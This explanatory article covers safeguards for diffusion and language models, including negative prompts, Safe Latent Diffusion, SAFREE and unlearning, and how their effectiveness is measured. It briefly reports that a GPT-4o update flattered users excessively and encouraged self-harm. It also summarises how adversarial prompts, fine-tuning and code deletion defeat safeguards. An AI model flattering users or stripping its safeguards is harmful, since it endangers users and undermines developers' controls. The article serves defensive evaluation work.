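# Sampling-time guidance and weight edits as safeguards for image and text generators

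## How image and text generators work, and where a safeguard can act

Safeguards for generative models are meant to keep an image or text generator from producing content that its developer wants to exclude, such as nudity, gore or instructions for making a weapon. Sampling-time guidance steers each generation as it runs, without changing the model. Weight edits change the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour, so that the content becomes hard to produce. This is called weight-level erasure in image models and unlearning in language models. An output classifier is a separate model that scores each output and blocks any that scores above a threshold. These methods fail in different ways, and which failures matter depends largely on who holds the weights.

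### The case of Stable Diffusion 1.4

Stable Diffusion is a text-to-image model whose developers published its weights in 2022. Though it is now old, much of the research on image safeguards still uses it, partly because its early versions so readily produce inappropriate images. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens in *Safe Latent Diffusion*. They searched Lexica, an online collection of prompts written by real users, for 26 keywords and phrases related to hate, violence, nudity and similar themes, and kept the prompts behind the top results. They named the resulting test set of 4,703 prompts I2P. They generated ten images for each prompt, and a pair of automatic classifiers flagged 39% of the images as inappropriate. The rate ranged from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking content. Yet a standard scorer of toxic language rated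 only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic.

The 39% does not apply to everyday use, because the search favoured prompts whose images already lay close to the keywords. One of the classifiers also flags some harmless pictures; Schramowski and colleagues put its false positives at roughly 9%. But human judges found a similar share of unsafe images. In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), three experts judged one new image for each I2P prompt and found nudity, violence or horror in 41%. Chen and colleagues also tried 500 highly toxic prompts from the message board 4chan. Only 23% of those images were unsafe, probably because insults and opinions give the model little to draw. A filter on bad words would therefore miss most of the unsafe I2P images and block many 4chan requests that lead to nothing objectionable.

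Much of this comes from the training data. Schramowski and colleagues gave the model a two-word prompt, a country's name followed by "body", and made 100 images for each of 50 countries. On average, 35% showed explicit nudity; for Japan the figure was over 75%. Of the 100 training images closest to the prompt for Japan, 90% were explicit, against an average of 22% across the countries. The prompt doesn't mention nudity, but the model reproduces an association from the web pages that supplied its training data. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* warns that the training set contains adult material and that the model is unfit for products without additional safety mechanisms.

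### From noise to image

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. To train one, developers add random noise to an image and adjust a neural network until it can estimate that noise from the noisy image. They repeat this with a very large number of images and at many noise levels. Training minimizes the average of ‖ε − e‖², where ε is the noise the developers added and e is the network's estimate of it, called the noise prediction. Nearly all sampling-time guidance works by changing this prediction.

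Generation runs the process backwards. The program starts from pure random noise, uses the network to predict the noise, subtracts a little of the predicted noise, and repeats. It takes many small steps, typically about 50, because predicting a clean picture from noise in one step is too hard. A component called the scheduler sets how much noise to remove at each step. The broad composition settles early and the fine detail late, so a safeguard can change the whole picture if it acts from the first step, but will mostly change the detail if it starts later.

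A latent diffusion model has three parts. One is an autoencoder, which compresses each image into a smaller array of numbers, called a latent, and all the denoising happens in this latent space. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this approach because diffusion models that work directly on pixels use much of their computation on detail that people can't see. In Stable Diffusion, the autoencoder compresses a 512 × 512 pixel image with three colour channels into a 64 × 64 grid with four channels, which has 48 times fewer numbers. After the last denoising step, a decoder turns the latent back into pixels in a single pass.

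The text encoder, a ready-made model named CLIP, converts the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one for each word or piece of a word. The denoising network, a U-Net, takes in the noisy latent, the step number and those vectors. In the network's cross-attention layers, each location in the unfinished image produces a query Q, and each piece of the prompt produces a key K and a value V. The layer then computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax gives the relevance of each piece of the prompt to each location, and the layer mixes the values for that location in those proportions. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, sort erasure methods by whether they change the text encoder, the cross-attention layers or the rest of the U-Net.

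### Classifier-free guidance

A network that simply follows its prompt-conditioned prediction tends to produce varied images that match the prompt loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a way to tighten the match, and most samplers for Stable Diffusion use it. At each step the program asks for two noise predictions and combines them:

e = e(empty) + s · (e(prompt) − e(empty))

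Here e(prompt) is the network's prediction given the user's text, and e(empty) is its prediction given an empty prompt, which approximates images in general. The difference between them is the text's contribution. The guidance scale, s, multiplies that contribution, and the sampler uses the resulting prediction, e. At s = 0 the text has no influence, and at s = 1 e equals e(prompt). *Generative Models* (2026) explains that above 1, sampling also moves away from the unguided prediction. The example code on Stable Diffusion's model card sets s to 7.5. If one entry of the latent has e(empty) = 0.20 and e(prompt) = 0.30, the guided value is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95, far above both predictions.

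The formula requires a network that can also predict noise from an empty prompt. To train one, developers delete the text from a random share of the training examples, 10% in the later stages of Stable Diffusion's training. (Ho and Salimans write the rule as (1 + w)e(prompt) − w·e(empty), which is equivalent when s = 1 + w.) Stronger guidance increases fidelity but reduces variety. Guidance also requires more computation, since 50 steps need 100 noise predictions.

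Ho and Salimans use Bayes' rule to motivate exaggerating the difference between the two predictions. If both predictions were exact, their difference would point in the direction that makes the unfinished image easier for a classifier to recognise as a picture of the prompt. Real networks are only approximately right, and Ho and Salimans note that the difference is then not, in general, the gradient of any classifier. The method is therefore not guaranteed to work, and neither are safeguards that reuse it, so their effectiveness has to be measured. A negative prompt is one such safeguard. It replaces the empty prompt with text naming the unwanted content, so that the push goes away from that content. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) instead adds a separate, more selective push.

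### From scores to words

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model takes the text so far and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The probability of token i is exp(lᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(lⱼ/T) over all tokens j, where lᵢ is the logit of token i and T is a setting called the temperature. The program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

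Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Halving the temperature changes them to 87%, 12% and 2%. A safeguard can also act on the logits, by subtracting enough from a token's logit before the draw that the token practically never appears. A developer can thus alter the logits during generation without changing the weights, just as they can alter the noise prediction in a diffusion model. Ho and Salimans present guidance as a substitute for low-temperature sampling, which gives blurry images when applied naively to diffusion.

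A language model ordinarily doesn't revise a token once it has generated it, so a classifier can check a partial answer. But a diffusion model revises the whole image at every step, and the early versions are mostly noise, which gives a classifier little to check.

### Five points where a safeguard can act

A developer can add a safeguard at five points between collecting data and delivering a result. Someone who has the weights and runs the model on their own machine can simply leave out the safeguards added at some of these points, but not at others.

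| Point | What the developer does | Can a holder of the weights leave it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removes unwanted material before training | No, though further training can teach it to the model |
| Weights | Edits or fine-tunes the trained model | No, unless an unedited copy is in circulation; further training can undo the edit |
| Prompt | Screens or rewrites the request | Yes |
| Sampling step | Changes the noise prediction or the logits | Yes |
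| Finished output | Scores the result and withholds it | Yes |

The bottom three rows have the same answer because these safeguards are in the program around the model. In the example code for Stable Diffusion, the user sets the guidance scale as an argument and can swap the scheduler with a few lines of code. The model's built-in safety checker is also a separate component. According to *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a text natolambert proposed for the model's page, the checker compares finished images with a fixed and deliberately hidden set of unsafe concepts. When Schramowski and colleagues gave Lexica's own image generator prompts whose results the checker normally withholds, it returned the images, apparently without restriction.

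Such add-ons still have some value in a public release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, grant that anyone with the weights can trivially disable or bypass them, but point out that they prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated actors. The I2P results lend some support to the point about accidental misuse, since many people who got gore from Stable Diffusion may not have wanted it.

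Changes to the training data or the weights stay with the model when it is copied, but they have weaknesses too. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers filtered sexual material out of the training images, still scored 40% on I2P, because the filter did not address the other categories and even sexual content fell only from 35% to 29%. Weight edits assume, as Xie and colleagues state, that a concept is at least partly separable from neighbouring concepts inside the network. An edit also protects only where people lack the original weights. The unedited Stable Diffusion weights have been public for years, so anyone who dislikes an edited version can download those instead.

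### Unusual prompts and altered models

A "robust" safeguard can mean one that still works against adversarial prompts, which are inputs that someone has written or searched for to bring the suppressed content back, or one that still works against a person who can change the code or the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two. Adversarial prompts threaten every model, open or closed, and publishing the weights also exposes a model to tampering.

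A safeguard can resist adversarial prompts and still be easy to remove, or the reverse. An output classifier on a company's server might catch nearly every adversarial prompt, but it wouldn't stop anyone who had downloaded it and deleted the line of code that calls it. A model whose weights have been edited to erase a concept has no such line to delete, but an oddly phrased prompt may still get it to generate the concept.

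Resistance to prompts and resistance to tampering are measured in different units. For prompts, the natural measure is the attacker's success rate over a given number of attempts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, reported that skilled attackers still got past the safeguards of language models about half the time when they had ten tries. If the tries were independent, the same system would have a success rate of about 7% per try, which sounds much better. For tampering, the measure is tamper resistance, the amount of further training needed to restore what the safeguard removed. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make this onerous. At present it is often easy. Bengio and colleagues cite research that reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 training examples,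 and Tse and colleagues cite a case with as few as ten, all unrelated to the removed knowledge.

Tse and colleagues observe that one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result. Everyone else can then download it, so the average user's skill is a poor measure of the risk of tampering. Closed services can also be vulnerable. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and researchers have used that access to override safeguards without seeing the weights.

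### Four criteria

The following sections compare methods on robustness, in both of these senses, and on three other criteria. One is the extra computation a method needs, both for one-time training or editing and for every output. A negative prompt adds almost no computation to a sampler that already makes two noise predictions per step. A method that needs a third prediction per step raises the total for a 50-step image from 100 predictions to 150.

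A safeguard causes collateral damage when it lowers picture quality, makes images less faithful to the prompt, or spoils harmless content that resembles the forbidden kind. Chen and colleagues found that methods which erase their target more thoroughly often degrade images in general, so a removal rate alone is not enough to judge a safeguard.

Finally, safeguards differ in how well they fit the kind of release. In a closed service, where people reach the model only through the developer's servers, the developer can act at all five points and correct mistakes later. In an open-weight release, where the developer publishes the weights, it can act only on the data and the weights, and only before publication. Casper and colleagues give two examples from OpenAI. When outside testers found in 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company went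 back to the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded over three million times a month.

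## Deciding what must not appear and how to measure it

To test a policy such as "no disturbing images", a developer has to name a target, collect prompts likely to produce it, and choose a detector that decides whether a picture contains it. Each choice affects the score. *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), another version of the benchmark introduced above, reports results for the strongest setting of SLD on the same prompts with two lists of unwanted words. SLD removed 90% of the unsafe images with the team's own list and 63% with the list that SLD's developers wrote. The detector checked for words from the team's list, which probably gave that list an advantage.

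### Choosing the target

People mostly agree on whether a picture contains an exposed body part, a gun or a particular person's face, so these are fairly well-defined targets. Artistic styles overlap, so testers rely on a classifier trained to tell them apart. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) uses a style classifier for art, the image-and-text model CLIP for objects, and NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, for nudity.

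In tests by Chen and colleagues, weight edits removed horror less well than nudity or violence. They point out that a picture can convey horror through mood and symbolism. They also tested how much of a theme a single word covers when used as a negative prompt. "Nudity" removed every unsafe image from prompts about nudity and 80% of those from prompts about sex, while "sex" removed only 15% of those from prompts about nudity. No word covered horror as well as "nudity" covered its theme. "Horror" removed 56% of the unsafe images from horror prompts and 5% of those from prompts about human flesh. "Human flesh" removed all the unsafe images from horror prompts, but only 47% of those from prompts about human flesh. These percentages seem to rest on 20 images or fewer per word, so small differences mean little. Still, a developer who wants to exclude horror should probably list concrete things,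 such as distorted faces and exposed bone, as well as the theme.

Some targets may not suit an image test. Chen and colleagues eventually left hate and extremism out of their benchmark because such content depends heavily on context and often has no distinctive look. A policy can still forbid such content, but the benchmark's scores are not evidence that a safeguard works against it.

### I2P and the failure of word lists

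Most of the image studies discussed here use I2P, whose prompts fall into seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Schramowski and colleagues kept up to 250 prompts for each search phrase. Lexica matched the phrase to the images rather than the wording of the prompts, which helps explain why so many prompts look mild. The set includes the random seed and guidance scale for each prompt, so other teams can reproduce the original images.

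Perspective, Google's tool for scoring comments, rated only 1.5% of these prompts as toxic. Chen and colleagues cross-tabulated its scores with human labels for the images. They found that 0.7% of I2P prompts scored at least 0.5 for toxicity and led to an unsafe image, while 43% scored lower and still led to one. A filter that blocked every prompt scoring 0.5 or more would therefore have stopped fewer than 2% of the unsafe images. Perspective estimates how offensive a text is to read, and a request for a painting of a battlefield surgeon isn't offensive, even if the resulting image is unsafe.

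I2P's category names describe searches and don't reliably indicate what the pictures show. Schramowski and colleagues' detectors flagged 40% of the images in the hate category, but Chen and colleagues found hateful content in only 0.15% of their I2P images, or about seven pictures. A developer can't test for hateful imagery by selecting that category.

### Counting what a safeguard removes

The erasure proportion (EP) compares the number of unsafe images with and without the safeguard:

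EP = (N₀ − N₁) / N₀

The erasure proportion is (N₀ − N₁)/N₀, where N₀ is the number of unsafe images from the original model and N₁ is the number from the same prompts with the safeguard on. Suppose 1,000 prompts give 400 unsafe images without the safeguard and 100 with it. The erasure proportion is 300/400, or 75%, but one image in ten is still unsafe. On a milder set of 1,000 prompts, a fall from 40 unsafe images to 10 is also 75%, but leaves one image in a hundred unsafe. A report should give both the erasure proportion and the share of images that are still unsafe.

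An early form of the erasure proportion appears in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), which gives the percentage change in nudity detections relative to Stable Diffusion 1.4. The erasure proportion is negative if the safeguard leads to more unsafe images. Chen and colleagues recorded several negative values, some of which may be noise. Only about 80 of their original images from 4chan prompts showed violence, so ten more or fewer violent images would change the proportion by 12 percentage points.

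For adversarial prompts, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of prompts that make the target reappear at least once. As with the attacks on language models described earlier, this rate means little without the number of attempts, which here is the number of images per prompt.

### Measuring damage to harmless images

A model that produced only grey squares would have a perfect erasure proportion. Testers therefore also run harmless prompts, often captions from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the generated images with real ones. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the tester computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of these lists for each set:

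FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better, but FID values are mainly useful for comparisons within one study. For the strongest SLD setting with the same list of unwanted concepts, Schramowski and colleagues report an FID of 18.8 on 30,000 captions, while Chen and colleagues report 29.6 on 10,000. FID can also differ from human judgments. In Schramowski and colleagues' tests, FID rose from 14.4 without SLD to 18.8 at the strongest setting, but at every setting about 63% of users judged the SLD image at least as good as the original.

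The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt. CLIP converts both into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, often multiplied by 100. A higher score is better on harmless prompts, but a successful safeguard should lower it on unsafe ones.

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) measures how different two images look, using features from a trained network; identical images score 0. It can show how much a safeguard changes a picture it should have left alone, but it may not separate methods well. When Chen and colleagues tested safeguards against unsafe content as a whole, all of them had LPIPS scores between 0.46 and 0.50, while their FIDs ranged from about 18 to 51.

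None of these averages shows whether a safeguard has damaged concepts similar to the target. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) measures this with a classifier. Unlearning accuracy measures how well the target was removed, in-domain retain accuracy measures how well the model still generates other concepts of the same kind, and cross-domain retain accuracy does the same for concepts of a different kind. If the target is one painter's style, other painters' styles are in-domain and dogs are cross-domain. The paper also averages the three scores, which can hide damage to similar concepts. For example, scores of 98%, 60% and 95% would average 84%, even though the model had lost much of its ability to imitate other painters.

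For nudity, Chen and colleagues take the proportion of breasts, genitals and buttocks that the safeguard erased and subtract the proportion for harmless parts such as feet and bellies. A negative result means that the safeguard erased a larger proportion of the harmless parts.

### How detectors distort the results

Schramowski and colleagues used two detectors, Q16 and NudeNet, and counted an image as inappropriate if either flagged it. Q16 was trained on images that people in the United States had rated from 1 (immoral) to 5 (moral), and it flags images whose predicted rating is below 2.5. Its training images included almost no explicit nudity, so the team added NudeNet to detect it.

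With the strongest SLD setting, the detectors still flagged 9% of I2P images, down from 39%. That is roughly Q16's false-positive rate, and Schramowski and colleagues assume that most of these images are false alarms. If the detectors flag every unsafe image and 9% of the safe ones, the original 39% corresponds to a true rate of about 33%, and the final 9% to a true rate of zero. The measured erasure proportion would then be 77%, although the true proportion would be 100%.

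Missed images distort the result less if the detector misses the same share before and after the safeguard is applied, because that share cancels out of the fraction. If the safeguard turns obvious cases into borderline ones that the detector misses, the two shares differ and no longer cancel.

NudeNet detects only body parts, so it can't measure violence or gore, and it would miss a sexual scene in which everyone is covered. Studies also differ in which parts they count. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitals. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* adds male and female breasts, and *Beyond Text Prompts* also counts buttocks, feet, armpits and bellies. A picture of a shirtless man on a beach would count as nudity in the last two studies but not in the first. The confidence threshold varies as well, from 0.6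 in *Beyond Text Prompts* to 0.8 in one test in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026).

Kil and colleagues point out that when a safeguard damages a model so badly that it produces meaningless noise, NudeNet and Q16 often classify the noise as safe. They propose instead that a vision-language model, which takes in images and answers in text, label each image as safe, partially unsafe, fully unsafe, or not relevant to the prompt, so that noise no longer counts as a success.

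Chen and colleagues checked four detectors against their three experts' labels. Apart from NudeNet, they tried:

- CLIP, which they used to find the closest match to an image among three unsafe themes and a neutral label.
- MHSC, a set of small classifiers trained on top of CLIP's image encoder, one for each theme.
- VQA, a visual question-answering model. They asked it whether the picture showed a list of things and flagged the image if the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.5.

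VQA agreed best with the experts overall, and its lead was wide for horror. Recall is the share of horrific images that a detector flags, precision is the share of flagged images that are horrific, and F1 combines the two.

| Detector, horror theme | Accuracy | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| CLIP | 75% | 48% | 53% |
| MHSC | 74% | 16% | 26% |

Accuracy can make a detector look better than it is when the target is rare. About 29% of the labelled images showed horror, so a detector that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 71%, nearly as high as MHSC's. On violence, CLIP's accuracy was 91%, but Chen and colleagues report that its recall was only 35%. NudeNet's 82% accuracy on nudity is also about what a detector would get by never flagging anything.

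Even with VQA, about a quarter of the images flagged as horror were not horror to the experts, judging by its recall and F1. VQA also tends to flag unclear faces as disturbing, so a safeguard that spoils faces could appear to increase horror. By contrast, a safeguard that reduces the whole picture to noise could get a perfect score from NudeNet.

### A minimum test sheet

A developer can cover the main risks with four sets of prompts and a stopwatch.

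| Test | What to run | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | Plain requests that name the target | Erasure proportion and share of images still unsafe |
| Indirect prompts | Requests that lead to the target without naming it, as most of I2P's do | The same, separately for each theme |
| Adversarial prompts | Inputs that someone wrote or searched for to defeat a safeguard | Attack success rate and number of attempts per prompt |
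| Harmless prompts | Everyday captions, and close neighbours of the target, such as swimwear if the target is nudity | FID, CLIP score and retention of the neighbours |
| Time per output | The same prompts on the same hardware, with the same number of steps | Seconds per output, with and without the safeguard |

The original model should get the same prompts and random seeds, and people should label a sample of both sets of images to estimate the detector's errors. The number of images tested limits what a good result can show. If 300 independent images include no unsafe ones, the true rate could be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level.

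Adversarial prompts need particular care. Chen and colleagues used 501 adversarial prompts from a tool that needs no access to the model's weights, and generated ten images for each. Giving every safeguard the same prompts makes the comparison fair, but an attacker who adapts to a specific safeguard may get past it more often than those prompts do.

Generation time is simpler to measure. Chen and colleagues measured about 3.7 seconds per image with SLD and 2.7 with an edited text encoder, which adds no computation during sampling.

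## Steering the sampler with negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion

Image generators handle negation badly. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Stable Diffusion almost always draws a mustache when asked for a gentleman without one. Generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion therefore accept a second text, the negative prompt. If the user types "a mustache" there, the sampler pushes the image away from mustaches. A developer can use this as a safeguard by listing unwanted content in the negative prompt of every request.

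### Replacing the empty prompt

Ordinary classifier-free guidance starts from e(empty) and moves s times the distance to e(prompt). A negative prompt takes the place of the empty one:

e = e(unsafe) + s · (e(prompt) − e(unsafe))

Here e(unsafe) is the noise prediction given the text that names the unwanted content. The same formula can be rearranged as

e = [e(empty) + s · (e(prompt) − e(empty))] − (s − 1) · (e(unsafe) − e(empty))

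The part in square brackets is ordinary guidance. The rest pushes the sample away from the unwanted content, with a multiplier of 6.5 when s is 7.5. The multiplier is the same for every entry of the latent and at every step, even if the image isn't becoming unsafe.

Koulischer and colleagues consider this a basic flaw. They argue that to exclude content c, one should draw images in proportion to p(x)(1 − p(c|x)), where p(x) is the probability of image x under the model and p(c|x) is the probability that x shows c. The resulting push has a multiplier proportional to p(c|x)/(1 − p(c|x)). This ratio is about 0.01 when the unfinished image has a 1% chance of showing the content, 1 at 50%, and 9 at 90%. A negative prompt instead corresponds to drawing images in proportion to p(x)/p(c|x)ᵏ, where k is the strength of the push, which favours images that are extremely unlike the unwanted content over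 images that merely lack it.

They tested both rules on a one-dimensional problem with known probabilities. Their dynamic version reproduced the intended distribution and the negative prompt did not, though they caution that the failure may be less severe in many dimensions. With Stable Diffusion, they must estimate p(c|x) as the image develops. The push then fades to nothing when the negative prompt is unrelated to the user's request.

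Using negative prompts as a safeguard also has a practical drawback. Schramowski and colleagues point out that users rely on them for ordinary creative work, and would lose them if the developer reserved the negative prompt field for safety.

### How SLD selects what to change

SLD keeps the empty prompt and adds a third noise prediction for the unsafe text. By default this text is a list of 20 terms, including "violence", "nudity", "drug use" and "cruelty". The guided prediction becomes

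e = e(empty) + s · (e(prompt) − e(empty) − γ)

γ = μ · (e(unsafe) − e(empty))

The safety term, γ, is again a push away from the unsafe text, but the factor μ can differ for each entry of the latent:

μ = min(1, s_S · |e(prompt) − e(unsafe)|) if e(prompt) − e(unsafe) < λ, and 0 otherwise

The threshold λ determines which entries SLD changes, and the safety scale s_S determines how quickly the factor rises to its ceiling of 1.

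Schramowski and colleagues' paper prints max(1, …) in this formula, which would make 1 a lower limit instead of an upper limit. That looks like a misprint. They describe the factor as clipped and say that a larger scale sets more values to 1. They refer readers to the code in Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion* pipeline, and a port of it, MindSpore Lab's *stable diffusion safe*, caps the factor at 1, as min(1, …) would. With max(1, …), a safety scale of 1,000 and a gap of 0.10 between the two predictions would give an absurdly large factor of 100.

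The recommended safety scales are so large that μ is close to an on/off switch. Where SLD is active, μ reaches 1 once the gap exceeds 0.005 at the weakest setting and 0.0002 at the strongest.

In this example, two entries of the latent both have e(empty) = 0.10 and e(prompt) = 0.30, and differ only in the prediction for the unsafe text. The example uses s = 7.5, and μ = 1 where SLD is active.

| Method | Guided value if e(unsafe) = 0.40 | Guided value if e(unsafe) = 0.05 |
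|---|---|---|
| Plain guidance | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Negative prompt | −0.35 | 1.925 |
| SLD | −0.65 | 1.60 |

When e(unsafe) is 0.40, the prompt and the unsafe text both raise the value above e(empty). The gap e(prompt) − e(unsafe) is −0.10, which is below the threshold, so SLD applies its push, which gives 0.10 + 7.5 × (0.20 − 0.30) = −0.65. When e(unsafe) is 0.05, the prompt raises the value and the unsafe text lowers it. The gap is 0.25, so SLD changes the entry only at its strongest setting, but the negative prompt still changes it.

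The rule is oddly asymmetric because it uses the sign of the gap. If all three predictions in the 0.40 case had the opposite sign, the gap would be +0.10 and SLD would usually do nothing, even though the prompt leads just as far towards the unsafe content. Noise is negative about as often as it is positive, so the selection probably misses many entries it is meant to catch.

### Warm-up, momentum and the four presets

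SLD has two more controls. During a warm-up period the sampler applies no safety push, so that the composition can form as it would have without the safeguard. Momentum then strengthens the push in entries where it keeps pointing the same way:

γₜ = μ · (e(unsafe) − e(empty)) + s_m · νₜ

νₜ₊₁ = β · νₜ + (1 − β) · γₜ

Here ν is a running average of earlier pushes, s_m is its weight and β sets how slowly it changes. If the new push in some entry were a constant g, the total push would approach g/(1 − s_m), or 2g when s_m is 0.5. Momentum accumulates during the warm-up, so at the Strong setting this entry would get a push of about 1.7g as soon as the warm-up ended. The accumulated momentum helps to remove unsafe content that has already formed by then.

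Schramowski and colleagues propose four presets. Medium is the default in Hugging Face's pipeline.

| Preset | Warm-up steps | Safety scale s_S | Threshold λ | Momentum weight s_m | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The Weak preset usually removes superficial blood splatters but not severe injuries. It may remove nudity from a plainly pornographic picture but leave it in an oil painting, which could suit an adult artist but not a child. Medium tends to put an otherwise nude person in something like a bikini, and the stronger presets add more clothing, up to something like a dress.

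Max works differently from the others. Its threshold of 1.0 is so high that nearly every entry falls below it, so SLD stops being selective. With μ = 1 everywhere and no momentum, its formula reduces to

e = e(empty) + s · (e(prompt) − e(unsafe))

This is the negative-prompt formula with a different starting point. Schramowski and colleagues found that the two methods often change images in similar ways. In the example above, Max would change the entry with e(unsafe) = 0.05 from 1.60 to 1.975, a slightly larger change than the negative prompt makes.

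### Results on I2P

Schramowski and colleagues used I2P to compare the four presets with a negative prompt made of the same 20 terms. The figures are percentages of images their detectors flagged.

| Prompts | No safeguard | Negative prompt | Weak | Medium | Strong | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 35 | 12 | 23 | 14 | 9 | 6 |
| Violence | 43 | 24 | 36 | 23 | 17 | 14 |
| Shocking | 52 | 28 | 41 | 30 | 20 | 13 |
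| All seven categories | 39 | 18 | 29 | 19 | 13 | 9 |

Schramowski and colleagues' conclusion that negative prompts work less well than SLD holds only for the Strong and Max settings. Medium is about equal to the negative prompt, and Weak is much worse. The gap at the stronger settings may be larger than it looks. After the previous section's correction for false alarms, about 10% of the images are truly unsafe with the negative prompt and 4% with Strong.

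SLD's Medium setting might still be preferable to a negative prompt if it changes images less. Schramowski and colleagues say it does and show examples, but they measured image quality only for SLD.

The averages also hide some prompts on which SLD does badly. In a random sample of 25 I2P prompts with ten images each, the worst prompt would be expected to have 96% of its images flagged without a safeguard, 72% with Strong and 60% with Max. False alarms inflate these figures, since a prompt can rank worst partly because the detectors wrongly flagged some of its images.

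SLD reduced the model's tendency to associate certain countries with nudity, but didn't eliminate it. On prompts made of a country's name followed by "body", the Strong setting lowered the average share of explicit images from 35% to about 9%, and Japan's share from over 75% to 12%. Countries with higher rates before SLD still tended to have higher rates with it, with a rank correlation of 0.52.

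SLD depends on what the model has learned about unsafe content, because it must predict what such content looks like to avoid it. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advise against removing all such material from the training data. But their results suggest that SLD is compatible with some filtering. On the same country test, 12% of images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, were explicit. The share was 9% with SLD on version 1.4 and 6% with SLD and filtered training data together.

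### Image quality and passes per step

Even the mildest preset, Weak, lowers image quality. FID rises from 14.43 without SLD to 15.81 with Weak, 16.90 with Medium, 18.28 with Strong and 18.76 with Max, so about a third of the total rise occurs with Weak. The match between image and caption hardly changes.

In the user study, Schramowski and colleagues generated 2,000 images per preset from DrawBench, a set of test prompts. Three crowdworkers compared each image with its unguided counterpart, and could answer that they had no preference. The 63% figure for quality given earlier comes from these votes, and about 60% rated the SLD image as at least as good a match to the prompt. Schramowski and colleagues infer that users slightly prefer SLD. But both percentages include ties, and 37% of the quality votes went to the original, so SLD won on quality only if fewer than about 26% of those votes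 were ties. They also report that voters moved from indifference towards preferring SLD as the settings got stronger, perhaps because the pictures became more cheerful, for example by showing happy pets.

Each prediction requires a pass through the denoising network. A negative prompt needs two passes per step, the same as plain guidance, while SLD needs three. In MindSpore Lab's port, the sampler makes the third pass even during the warm-up, when it's needed only for momentum. The time per image rises proportionally less than the number of passes (from 2.7 seconds to 3.7 in the timings above), probably because some of the work, such as decoding the finished latent, stays the same.

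Hugging Face has since deprecated its SLD pipeline. People can still run it, but the company no longer tests it or accepts changes to it.

### Removing the unsafe part of the prompt

SAFREE, a method from 2025, changes the prompt's embedding, the list of vectors that the text encoder produces. *When Safety Collides* (2026) describes the main operation as a projection. The developer embeds a list of unsafe words and treats the space spanned by their vectors as unsafe. SAFREE then removes whatever part of the prompt's vectors lies in that space. If the columns of a matrix C are independent unsafe vectors and p is a vector from the prompt, the standard formula for such a projection is

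p′ = p − C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀp

If the only unsafe direction were (1, 0), the projection would change the vector (3, 4) to (0, 4). The projection happens before sampling and adds no passes through the network. SAFREE also adjusts the network's attention during sampling.

*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) compares SLD and SAFREE on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using three sets of adversarial prompts for nudity. It also combines each method with Safety-Guided Flow (SGF), from ICLR 2026. The first three numeric columns give the attack success rate.

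| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | FID, harmless captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 81% | 96% | 25.0 |
| SLD | 48% | 63% | 88% | 36.5 |
| SAFREE | 28% | 35% | 60% | 25.3 |
| SLD with SGF | 23% | 35% | 30% | 36.8 |
| SAFREE with SGF | 5% | 16% | 42% | 23.7 |

SAFREE was better than SLD on all three collections and barely affected FID. SLD had looked strong on I2P but stopped few of the MMA-Diffusion prompts. These tests come from a paper that proposes a competing method, so its team may have tuned the older methods less carefully than their inventors would have. At each step, the proposed method either suppresses unsafe content, applies a milder correction that protects the rest of the prompt, or makes no correction. Adding it to SLD lowered the Ring-A-Bell rate from 48% to 9%, and adding it to SAFREE lowered the rate from 28% to 2.5%.

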